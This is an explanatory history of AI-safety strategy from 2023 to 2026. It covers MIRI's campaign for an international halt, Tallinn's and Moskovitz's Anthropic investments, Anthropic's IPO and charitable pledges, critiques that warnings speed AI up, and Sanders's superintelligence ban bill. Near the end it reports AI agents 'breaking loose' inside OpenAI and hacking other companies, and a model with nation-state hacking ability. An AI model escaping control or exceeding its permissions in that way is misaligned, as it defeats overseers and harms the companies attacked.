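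Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. If governments would not yet agree to stop AI development, he wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt quickly if they later changed their minds.

He also had to explain how a halt would end. MIRI still wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but regulators might not be able to tell when it had become safe. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter minds. Readers objected that copying a mind was probably many decades away, and that a person with superhuman powers might destroy everyone else by accident.

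Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic since his TIME article. He now doubted that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough, because he thought present institutions could not tell real alignment research from bogus research. Wei Dai, who had been arguing with him about strategy since 2004, argued that if this was true, policymakers could not tell that Yudkowsky was right about the difficulty of alignment either. Dai asked why MIRI staked its whole case on that difficulty when there were other reasons to slow down.

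Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the new strategy. In a note to the update, one staff member argued that in the medium to long term MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and that in the next one to three years it could achieve more by persuading decision-makers at the labs than by hoping for substantial regulation. Most readers who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change. One predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but would succeed in discouraging people from doing technical research.

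### How MIRI meant to persuade governments

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy by Gretta Duleba, who managed its media work (MIRI, 2024). Her stated objective was to persuade the major powers to end work worldwide on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time.

Duleba expected ordinary politics to reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that AI would otherwise kill everyone, including their own children. She therefore wanted to reach politicians and their staff directly, along with national security advisers and voters. She did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think she had to. But she still wanted to debate technical people, because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

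Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, save up credibility and avoid seeming strange. She answered that many other organisations were already doing this, and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but expressed milder views in public. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a mild message would not produce drastic laws. MIRI would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI, because she thought others were better at both. It also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who was already short of time and energy. Its plans included a short book for general readers, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025.

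### Would a pause be worth more later?

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how AI might transform the economy, supported the statement on extinction but not the six-month letter. He explained why in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism.

Shulman expected progress to become much faster once AI could do most of the work of improving AI. A lab might then have only two months to make a dangerous system safe, and a pause that extended this to six months or two years could make an enormous difference. Politicians would also have much clearer evidence of danger by then. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved less and might have used up people's willingness to pause again.

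Like Scott Alexander, he worried that if only the labs that feared extinction paused, the least worried companies would catch up. If only the United States paused, it would lose some of its lead over China and have less room to slow down later without falling behind. The letter covered training large models but not building chip factories or data centres, so rivals could have used the pause to accumulate hardware. He preferred measures that gave governments information and the power to intervene, such as President Biden's executive order requiring companies to report on the training of powerful new models.

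The value of an early pause depends heavily on whether it makes a later one harder, as an invented example shows. Suppose a month of pause is worth 1 unit now and 10 units near the danger, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of a twelve-month pause near the danger. Waiting for that later pause has an expected value of 24 units. A six-month pause now adds 6 units, so it is worth having unless it cuts the chance of the later pause below 15 per cent. If it raises that chance to 30 per cent, the total expected value is 42 units.

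Katja Grace thinks an early pause would raise the chance of a pause when it matters most. In *AI pause*, she argues that people should not attempt the most important action in the world for the first time at that point. Many members of the public dislike AI but believe nobody can stop it, and she thinks a successful pause would show them otherwise. She also doubts that anyone will recognise the last safe moment to pause, because developers already can't tell how dangerous each new model is.

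*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* adds that waiting makes a pause more expensive and harder to enforce. AI that can do human work will earn a great deal of money. If it can help researchers make AI safe, it can also help them make AI more capable, and progress in capability is easier to measure. Inspectors now have to watch a few large teams, but they might one day have to look for a single person in a garage with a good model.

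Shulman argued mostly against a voluntary or unilateral pause, and said he might feel differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. MIRI was asking for such an agreement, so his objection applies more to the letter than to MIRI's policy. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might transform the world, disagreed with MIRI more directly. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, because by then AI could help more with the problems a pause is meant to solve. But he supported efforts toward a pause, since the world was very far from one.

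Campaigners might also get only part of what they ask for. *We're Not Ready* said the world was unprepared for even early versions of dangerous AI, but warned that calling for a pause immediately might produce a "partial pause", with rules in some countries and not others. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thought campaigners should still ask for everything they wanted, because treating a pause as unrealistic helps make it so. She expected even a pause in America alone to slow other countries, because they copy American research. Shulman accepted that it would slow them somewhat but thought America's lead would still shrink. He also warned against intermediate goals that make a global agreement only slightly more likely and leave everyone much worse off if it fails.

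### Power, access and enforcement

A halt of the kind Yudkowsky described would require somebody to control the world's supply of advanced chips. One LessWrong commenter thought this would make a permanent world dictatorship more likely, because whoever controlled the chips could dominate everyone else. The commenter was answering someone who feared that a race would move too fast for governments to follow and might leave Sam Altman as dictator. Yudkowsky's rule that no government or army may train large models removes part of the danger, since the enforcers could not legally build the AI they deny to others. However, they would still decide who got chips and whose data centres to bomb, and someone would have to make sure they obeyed their own rule.

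MIRI's bluntness also risked its access to the people who build AI and advise governments. Duleba accepted that some of them might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it, but thought its reputation for honesty was worth more in the long run. Richard Ngo, who was still at OpenAI, described a different problem with public campaigning. He had once hesitated to say publicly what he believed because he imagined Conjecture putting the quotation on the side of a truck. Lab employees who fear this may be less frank with the people who want the labs to be open about the danger.

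The hardest practical question was whether anyone could enforce a treaty. Yudkowsky did not require every country to join, because that would make the plan impossible. On LessWrong, a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* proposed a gentler start, in which governments and labs would promise to stop only if enough others did. A lab could then support a halt without falling behind, but the proposal doesn't address countries that refuse to promise or secretly cheat.

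MIRI set up a technical governance team to study how governments could monitor computing power, and in 2025 the team helped write a draft treaty. In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI said this work had been mostly high-level and was only beginning to address practical details, such as tamper-proof ways to verify how people use chips. So when MIRI asked governments to halt AI in 2024, it had a clear idea of what they should forbid but had not yet worked out how to catch violators.

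### Why not sooner?

People had been asking since at least 2022 why the community did not oppose the labs, and in December of that year Grace argued for taking a slowdown seriously. Bourgon explained that MIRI had waited because an international agreement had seemed so obviously hard to reach and enforce that, until recently, it had much more hope of using aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous AI. MIRI changed its mind when this hope shrank and the public responded better than it had expected.

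Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation. He wrote after the TIME article that he had spent twenty years trying to ensure there were other options because he did not expect governments to choose a halt. The day after the article appeared, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had assumed a halt had no popular support, but "maybe I assumed incorrectly." Friends had kept telling him that people outside the technology industry, on first hearing of the danger, thought that maybe we shouldn't build AGI.

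MIRI also had more mundane reasons for stepping back from outreach. Someone writing for MIRI recalled that it had expected to be happy with how leaders in effective altruism would handle outreach, and that its own research had seemed more urgent. Another commenter said that politics tends to be hostile to clear thinking, and that MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality had wanted to create an environment where people could think clearly.

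MIRI thus presented the turn mainly as a response to new circumstances. Bourgon acknowledged one past error, the assumption behind MIRI's original plan to build AI as fast as possible. At the end of 2024 MIRI added that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". But Bourgon did not call the failure to campaign earlier a mistake or discuss whether MIRI had helped the labs. Duleba came closest to calling that failure a mistake when she wrote that many people who knew about the danger had kept silent for years, or spoken only to other insiders, and asked them to reconsider. She addressed this to MIRI's supporters and did not say whether it applied to MIRI.

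Ngo wrote that the "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT, as he and others had told Yudkowsky at the time. He thought they should now trust their own theories less more generally, including their confidence that AI would advance very suddenly and probably kill everyone. One of the people he was criticising admitted to having been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because no policy seemed likely to help. This person had since decided to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works less when he did not back it with a clear model. But they also thought it was too early to call the pessimism wrong, since governments might still do something catastrophically counterproductive.

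Another of Ngo's remarks makes the delay easier to excuse. He thought people take the danger from AI seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI, so the new interest in regulation was probably impossible before ChatGPT. If he was right, a MIRI campaign in 2018 would probably have found few listeners, and MIRI owed its later opportunity to a product it would not have wanted anyone to release. When someone in the same discussion suggested that OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, another reader answered that this would have delayed the public's awakening by just as long.

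MIRI could still have prepared. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a researcher recalled that in 2022, before ChatGPT, he expected a flood of interest. He thought better language models would soon make Google see AI as a threat to its search engine. He had also noticed well-connected guests at a rich person's party becoming anxious. He cut back his technical work and began writing introductory material. That spring, MIRI's best-known publication was Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity.

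In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai argued that MIRI's earlier plan, from about 2013, to build a world-altering AI itself was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team working fast and in secret could miss a fatal flaw, just as cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure and discovered years later that the proofs relied on a false assumption. The team would also be risking everyone's lives without asking them. These were reasons to pause AI development no matter who was doing it. But Dai thought MIRI and its supporters had argued against them to defend the plan, so the community never absorbed them. He believed this had made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

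One commenter answered that MIRI's plan to build AI probably had little effect on the race, because Hassabis would hardly have seen MIRI as a rival. The commenter thought that if Yudkowsky had brought AGI closer, it was by talking about it and introducing people. Another commenter defended the plan, arguing that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a group that really knew how to make it safe might be right to go first. Dai replied that he would be more inclined to forgive MIRI if it had said at the time that nobody should build AGI, but he could not remember it saying so before its latest change of strategy. The same commenter asked him for evidence that MIRI had drowned out calls for a pause.

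## 2021 to 2026: investors' second thoughts about Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main supporters, co-founded the institute that published the 2023 pause letter. Two years earlier he had led the first investment round in Anthropic, one of the labs he now wanted to pause. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, invested in the same round. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, both men had made a great deal of money from a company they had doubts about.

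### Tallinn's "Plan A"

In Semafor's April 2023 interview *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn traced his fear of AI to four hours he spent with Yudkowsky in a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. Through MIRI he met many of the people who would build the field, including Dario Amodei. He later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, among them DeepMind, where he also sat on the board. He said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care."

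Tallinn also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei there regularly, but never invested in the company. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start another lab, Tallinn contacted him at once, and eventually led a round that raised $124 million. The EA Forum entry on Anthropic lists Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, among the other investors. Tallinn was pleased that a lab focused on safety would exist. "On the other hand, this is proliferation," he said, meaning that one more competitor might speed everyone up.

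By the time of the interview, Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign the pause letter, and complained that people who were worried in private avoided acting in public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was much more careful than any other lab, and gave it credit for holding back its chatbot Claude. But he was not sure it should be building such systems: "I'm not sure if anyone should be." He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that developers could use to train a model.

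An investor can consistently want every lab to stop and want careful people to own the labs until they do. But Tallinn's investment did not let him decide what Anthropic did. He had not taken a board seat, but had argued for giving one to somebody he trusted, Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director. Muehlhauser did join the board, but Tallinn still could not get the company to sign a letter.

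### Moskovitz gives his stake away

Moskovitz invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. He became a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. He was also paying for much of the world's AI safety research and a good deal of AI policy work, so critics could say his grants protected his investment. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

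The transfer meant he could no longer profit personally, but it did less to resolve the conflict of interest in his grantmaking, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares can give away more when Anthropic does well.

On the day the shares began trading, Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety". The newspaper thought he was distancing himself from the company. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduced part of the newspaper's article on LessWrong. According to the excerpt, Moskovitz had posted several times that he worried Anthropic, and AI in general, was moving too fast for society to control.

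### When does friendly money displace other money?

Tallinn's philosophy works only if someone else would have invested in his place, and it also depends on what that person does with the money instead. For example, a lab might want to raise $100 million and get $20 million of it from an investor who cares about safety.

| What the other investors do | Extra money for this lab | Extra money for rival labs | Extra money for AI |
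|---|---|---|---|
| They would have paid, and now spend the $20 million outside AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They would have paid, and now give the $20 million to a rival | 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| They would not have paid | $20 million | 0 | $20 million |

The friendly investor can therefore replace other investors' money dollar for dollar at one lab and still add $20 million to the field. If the rival lab is less careful, this is worse than adding to the first lab's funding.

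In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, Tallinn said he thought that without his money, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps on better terms for the founders. He believed the founders did not want profit-seeking investors to shape their early strategy. One of his critics agreed that in 2021 Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. If they are right, his money did little to speed up Anthropic. But venture capitalists who specialise in AI tend to look for another company when they miss one, so some of the money he displaced probably went to Anthropic's competitors.

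Tallinn also brought Anthropic more than money. He accepted that having investors known for caring about safety may have helped the company recruit, though he wasn't sure. His critic thought Anthropic could have lost much of its support if the whole community had withheld its endorsement, which venture capitalists could not have replaced.

Investors make the most difference when they pay for something scarce. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo complains that people in AI safety have sought out such investments, and cites the fund Situational Awareness, which put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production.

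An investor can displace other investors' money only while a lab is small. Google had put $300 million into Anthropic by early 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, had bought $500 million of non-voting shares, which its administrators sold for $884 million after the exchange collapsed. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tallinn's entire round was less than a thousandth of that total.

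### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Tallinn also invested so that he could give the profits to AI safety. If the $20 million stake in the example grows tenfold, it yields $200 million for safety research, perhaps far more than the investment added to AI. He also saw the investment as a hedge, because he expects the world to need his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should be worth most.

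Owners of a private company often cannot sell their shares, which weakens the hedge. Tallinn admitted that if AGI arrives very soon, his policy "does not work too well". Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of his money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said that the fund's list of grants left out about half of his giving. These sums are large for a small field but much smaller than his wealth on paper.

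He conceded that his critics had a fair point if they were judging a policy rather than a single investment. One worried investor who stays out may change nothing, but if every such investor follows the same rule, their combined choices could matter. Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, did not think people's decisions were linked closely enough for this argument to work. He had refused because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour.

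Tallinn had also worried about signalling approval, and had called Soares and Yudkowsky to discuss it. He still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. His critic suggested that he should at least publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of working there could take them into account. That would have been easy, and it would have partly answered Dai's first objection.

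### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some early backers thought they had an assurance that limited the harm. Moskovitz came away from a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", meaning it would not release a model clearly better than everyone else's. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 and understood much the same. In his account, Anthropic would train models as good as any in the world and do safety research on them, but release only second-best models and let somebody else move first. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

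Anthropic was vaguer in public. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It started offering Claude more widely once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it had to make every effort not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Many people on LessWrong were surprised, and some accused Amodei of having misled an investor.

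Anthropic's employees had different memories of its early policy on advancing the state of the art. One had understood, before joining, that the company would think carefully about each release but might well advance the state of the art. Another, long active in the community, had hardly heard of a promise not to do so before Claude 3. A third reportedly said that belief in such a promise had been widespread in 2022. Several told a LessWrong writer at a social event that the company had held back for a time, but that this was "never an explicit commitment".

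That writer suggested that Moskovitz and Branwen might have read too much into Amodei's words, or that Amodei might have expressed himself badly, changed his mind or deliberately misled them. The writer thought even an honest misunderstanding was serious when the speaker was raising enormous sums to build something dangerous.

There is good evidence that the impression was shared. Moskovitz and Branwen are very different people, but both heard the same policy from the same man, and Anthropic's first two Claude models were consistent with it. The evidence for a binding promise is much weaker, because nobody has produced one in writing. Perhaps Anthropic intended to stay behind its competitors and gave this up after ChatGPT, when companies began racing openly. The Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in September 2023 makes training and releasing stronger models conditional on safety measures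 but does not require the company to let others go first.

If Anthropic's strategy changed, the company should have told the people who had supported it because of the old one. When a member of its safety staff later asked on LessWrong what the company should do differently, one of the first suggestions was to clarify what it had promised in its early years.

Anthropic has since moved further from the policy that Moskovitz described. Mowshowitz reads the company's 2026 filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also concludes that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

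### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's own argument for being at the frontier is about safety research. Its leaders thought the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. They concluded that they needed to build such models or be close to people who did.

An early employee defended the company in the same discussion as Tallinn. The employee had written down reasons to quit, either before joining or as new commitments arose. These included a severe or wilful breach of the scaling policy, and the abolition of the company's oversight trust without a good replacement. None of these had happened, and the employee still thought Anthropic was an extraordinarily good way to make AI go well. The employee also thought commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy.

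The essay *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3 with an economic argument. If OpenAI alone had the best product, it could charge high prices, and investors would expect enormous profits. If several labs are about equally good, investors can't tell who will win, so they divide their money. They also expect competition to reduce eventual profits.

This defence assumes that the amount of money available for AI is roughly fixed, or at least doesn't grow because of the competition. Anthropic's fundraising makes that hard to believe, although nobody knows how much OpenAI would have raised without Anthropic. One commenter guessed that the venture capital would otherwise have gone mostly to a start-up that cared less about safety, and that Google and other big companies would have spent their share on their own AI. The commenter thought diverting Google's money and computing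 power to Anthropic was probably good. That is a better defence, because it depends only on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would have had the money.

Critics answered that a lab could do most of this from slightly behind. One guessed that a model 25 per cent worse would not be much less profitable, and thought it would be better for Anthropic to close if it could not survive that way. There is now a little evidence that a lab can survive a brief lag. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue growth slowed but was still 45 per cent over three months. But a lab that announced it would always lag might find it harder to raise money for chips or keep its best researchers.

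### Who gains from the share sale

Anthropic applied to go public on 26 October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. An early investor who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast can sell shares or give them away, but cannot outvote the founders.

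The company sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The rise in its value has made Tallinn a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Lichtenberg calculated from the filing, in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), that each founder owned about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion.

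Much of this wealth may go to charity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the various commitments cover roughly 20 per cent of its shares. The values below are at the offering price and follow from figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
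| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has given no timetable |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $46 billion | Three shares for each one from longer-serving staff, one for one from newer staff |
| Co-founders' pledges of 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding |

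According to the filing, the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intend. The board can add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline.

None of the four is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whom AI has harmed. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Pollard (2026) found, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for donations from the staff. Still, if only 1 per cent of the $248 billion in the table went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2.5 billion, some sixty times what Tallinn's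 fund gave in 2024.

### Living on a lab's share price

Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* presents Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as likely to be one of the main channels for the new money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the organization is closely tied to Anthropic through its co-founder, Karnofsky, although the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism.

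The most obvious risk is that the pledged money will lose value. A $1 fall in the share price cuts the commitments in the table, excluding the founders' pledges, by about $1.6 billion, and the price moved by more than $30 within the first three days of trading. Many effective altruists remember the collapse of FTX in 2022, which wiped out donations that charities were counting on. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their Anthropic shares as soon as they are allowed to and holding other assets.

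Selling Anthropic shares would not remove the pressure on recipients of the money to favour the company. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter worried that people who expected Anthropic's wealth to fund their work might, without being asked, criticise it less, attack OpenAI more, or propose policies that suited Anthropic. Someone else suggested that staff who judge whether a model is safe should not own shares in the company that makes it. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares did not affect their decisions much and that the good they could do with the money was worth it.

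The conflict of interest is sharpest over whether to halt AI development. Before Karnofsky joined Anthropic, a commenter told him that he might be among the ten people who would lose most if governments paused AI. He answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. A safety group whose donors hold Anthropic shares would face a similar conflict on a smaller scale, since a successful campaign for a halt would probably reduce its income. Tallinn wanted his wealth to rise and fall with the progress of AI, so that he would have most to give when the danger was greatest. But this link also gives a group that depends on such wealth a reason to keep quiet if it wants to stop AI.

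## 2025 to 2026: the campaign for a ban and the charge that warnings speed up AI

Some safety groups may have had financial reasons to keep quiet about halting AI development, but MIRI and its allies spent 2025 and 2026 calling for a halt as publicly as they could. Critics suspected that the campaign's warnings would speed up development instead, because people who hear that AI will be enormously powerful may want to build it.

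Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, made this case in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in the magazine Palladium on 31 January 2025. He wrote that two decades of advocacy had "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent", and compared the campaigners to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to the building of coal plants.

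In his account, campaigners spread the belief that superintelligence is achievable and would be supremely powerful. Ambitious people accept this, ignore the advice to be careful, and start labs. In the 2010s those people were software entrepreneurs. Now the campaigners are telling governments the same thing. He says the US government has developed every important new technology of the past hundred years for military purposes, and he expects it to do so with superintelligence. Many of the same researchers would then continue their work in military labs, "mouthing platitudes about 'safety'".

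### Did the warnings do it, or the help?

Landau-Taylor relies mostly on familiar cases: the early money that Thiel and Tallinn put into DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI months after Musk and Sutskever signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and FTX's investment in Anthropic. He adds that from 2015 to 2022 the leaders of AI labs came to effective altruist conferences to speak and recruit, with the organisers' full support.

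Some of the details are wrong or overstated. He calls Tallinn a critical early investor in DeepMind, though Tallinn had missed the first round. When he discusses the Future of Life Institute's role in launching OpenAI, he describes the institute as funded by Open Philanthropy, but those grants began only after the Puerto Rico conference.

A larger problem is that most of Landau-Taylor's cases involve money and staff rather than warnings. Thiel, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and FTX supplied money, and the conferences supplied staff. People who believed AI was dangerous were helping labs they hoped would be careful. Only the founding of OpenAI clearly fits his account of a warning that inspired people to build AI, and even there Altman's stated reason was that nobody could stop AI and somebody other than Google should build it first. Campaigners for a ban give labs neither money nor recruits,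 and they argue that governments can stop AI. Landau-Taylor's history is therefore better evidence against befriending AI companies than against campaigning to close them.

He also recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected publicity to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He says both agreed that this was entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk or seemed especially interested. This is one man's memory of private conversations, but if it is accurate, MIRI's leadership took the risk knowingly. That matters for judging blame, though it doesn't show how much the publicity sped up AI research.

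Landau-Taylor admits that he and others wrongly expected competition with foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race. Instead, American companies competed for profit. His new prediction is again about governments, so the earlier mistake is a reason to treat it with caution.

He also doubts that delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a government in 2035 may handle AI less competently than one in 2025. But delay also gives researchers more time to work on alignment, which could help even if governments do not improve. He grants that Yudkowsky's proposal to stop AI until people have made themselves much more intelligent would at least address the problem if all its assumptions were true, but he thinks it would probably require a worldwide ban lasting a century or more.

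### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on 16 September 2025. MIRI had called the book its major attempt to warn policymakers and the public. LessWrong's *IABIED* (2025) reproduces the book's thesis that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

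The book calls for an international halt. Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors to monitor every large collection of advanced chips, and suggest a limit as low as eight of the best GPUs of 2024 for anyone outside that system. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, because such research lets people do more with the chips they have.

Their thesis applies to careful builders as well as careless ones, so it rules out both MIRI's own earlier plan to build superintelligence and the government programme that Landau-Taylor predicted. In the month the book appeared, MIRI (2025) considered a world that bans all frontier AI development except one project under tight international control, and concluded that everyone dying was still by far the most likely outcome.

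The book immediately became a bestseller. Its admirers ranged from the actress Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post with the same title as the book that, since he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors, the least he could do was update his views. Clara Collier reviewed the book critically in the magazine Asterisk, and one reader quoted at length from her review in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal.

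Evidence that the book changed policy is harder to find. MIRI reported that various members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier. But it added that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action." The politicians' comments are weak evidence, because politicians are usually polite to authors. One rationalist commenter thought the book had affected the public less than *AI 2027*, a scenario published earlier that year, but was not confident and admitted to being angry with Yudkowsky at the time.

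### The campaign in 2026

The campaign soon spread beyond the book. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in AI safety were sponsoring social media posts and working with online celebrities such as Hank Green. Jeffrey Ladish, who had urged people in 2022 to "play to your outs", appeared in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that the film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, though MIRI thought the film had not reached a critical mass.

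MIRI's new project, AI StopWatch, publishes daily news and commentary. It covers extinction but also jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those other subjects will stay for its main argument. This is a mild form of the alliance that worried Habryka, although MIRI says its writers give their honest opinions on each subject. MIRI also published a sample treaty, an article calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and a comparison of four ways the world might govern AI. MIRI concluded that all of them except a halt carried an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

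*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had changed by the book's first anniversary. It counted the book's reception among the good news, including Representative Brad Sherman holding up a copy in Congress in January. Much of the review, however, is about AI itself. By March, Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incidents had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

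These events made the book's warnings more believable, but they make it hard to tell how much effect the book had. A politician who became alarmed in September 2026 might have read the book or just the news. The authors gave away 1,000 electronic copies and asked for "all hands on deck". MIRI had already urged its supporters to ask their representatives to back an international halt.

### Bernie Sanders's bill

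The campaign's best-known ally in Congress was Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who has twice run for president. His concern had several sources. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) describes a public discussion he held with Geoffrey Hinton in November 2025. Early the next year he met technology leaders in California. Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* reports that he then told an audience at Stanford that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about what was coming. He also made a popular video with Ladish.

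In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, cites the 2023 pause letter and recent remarks by Hassabis and Amodei, who said they would support slowing down if others did too. On 30 April Sanders held a forum on AI as an existential threat, where he said the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the subject. Two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, took part, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, another panellist wrote of feeling vindicated when a senator spoke loudly and clearly about human extinction.

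Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office justifies the bill mainly by citing that summer's incidents and the labs' earlier promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind.

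The bill resembles MIRI's policy but differs in two ways. It would let advanced AI development resume once a regulator had rules in place, whereas MIRI's halt would last until people understood AI far better. But the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, while MIRI still hopes that humanity will build it one day.

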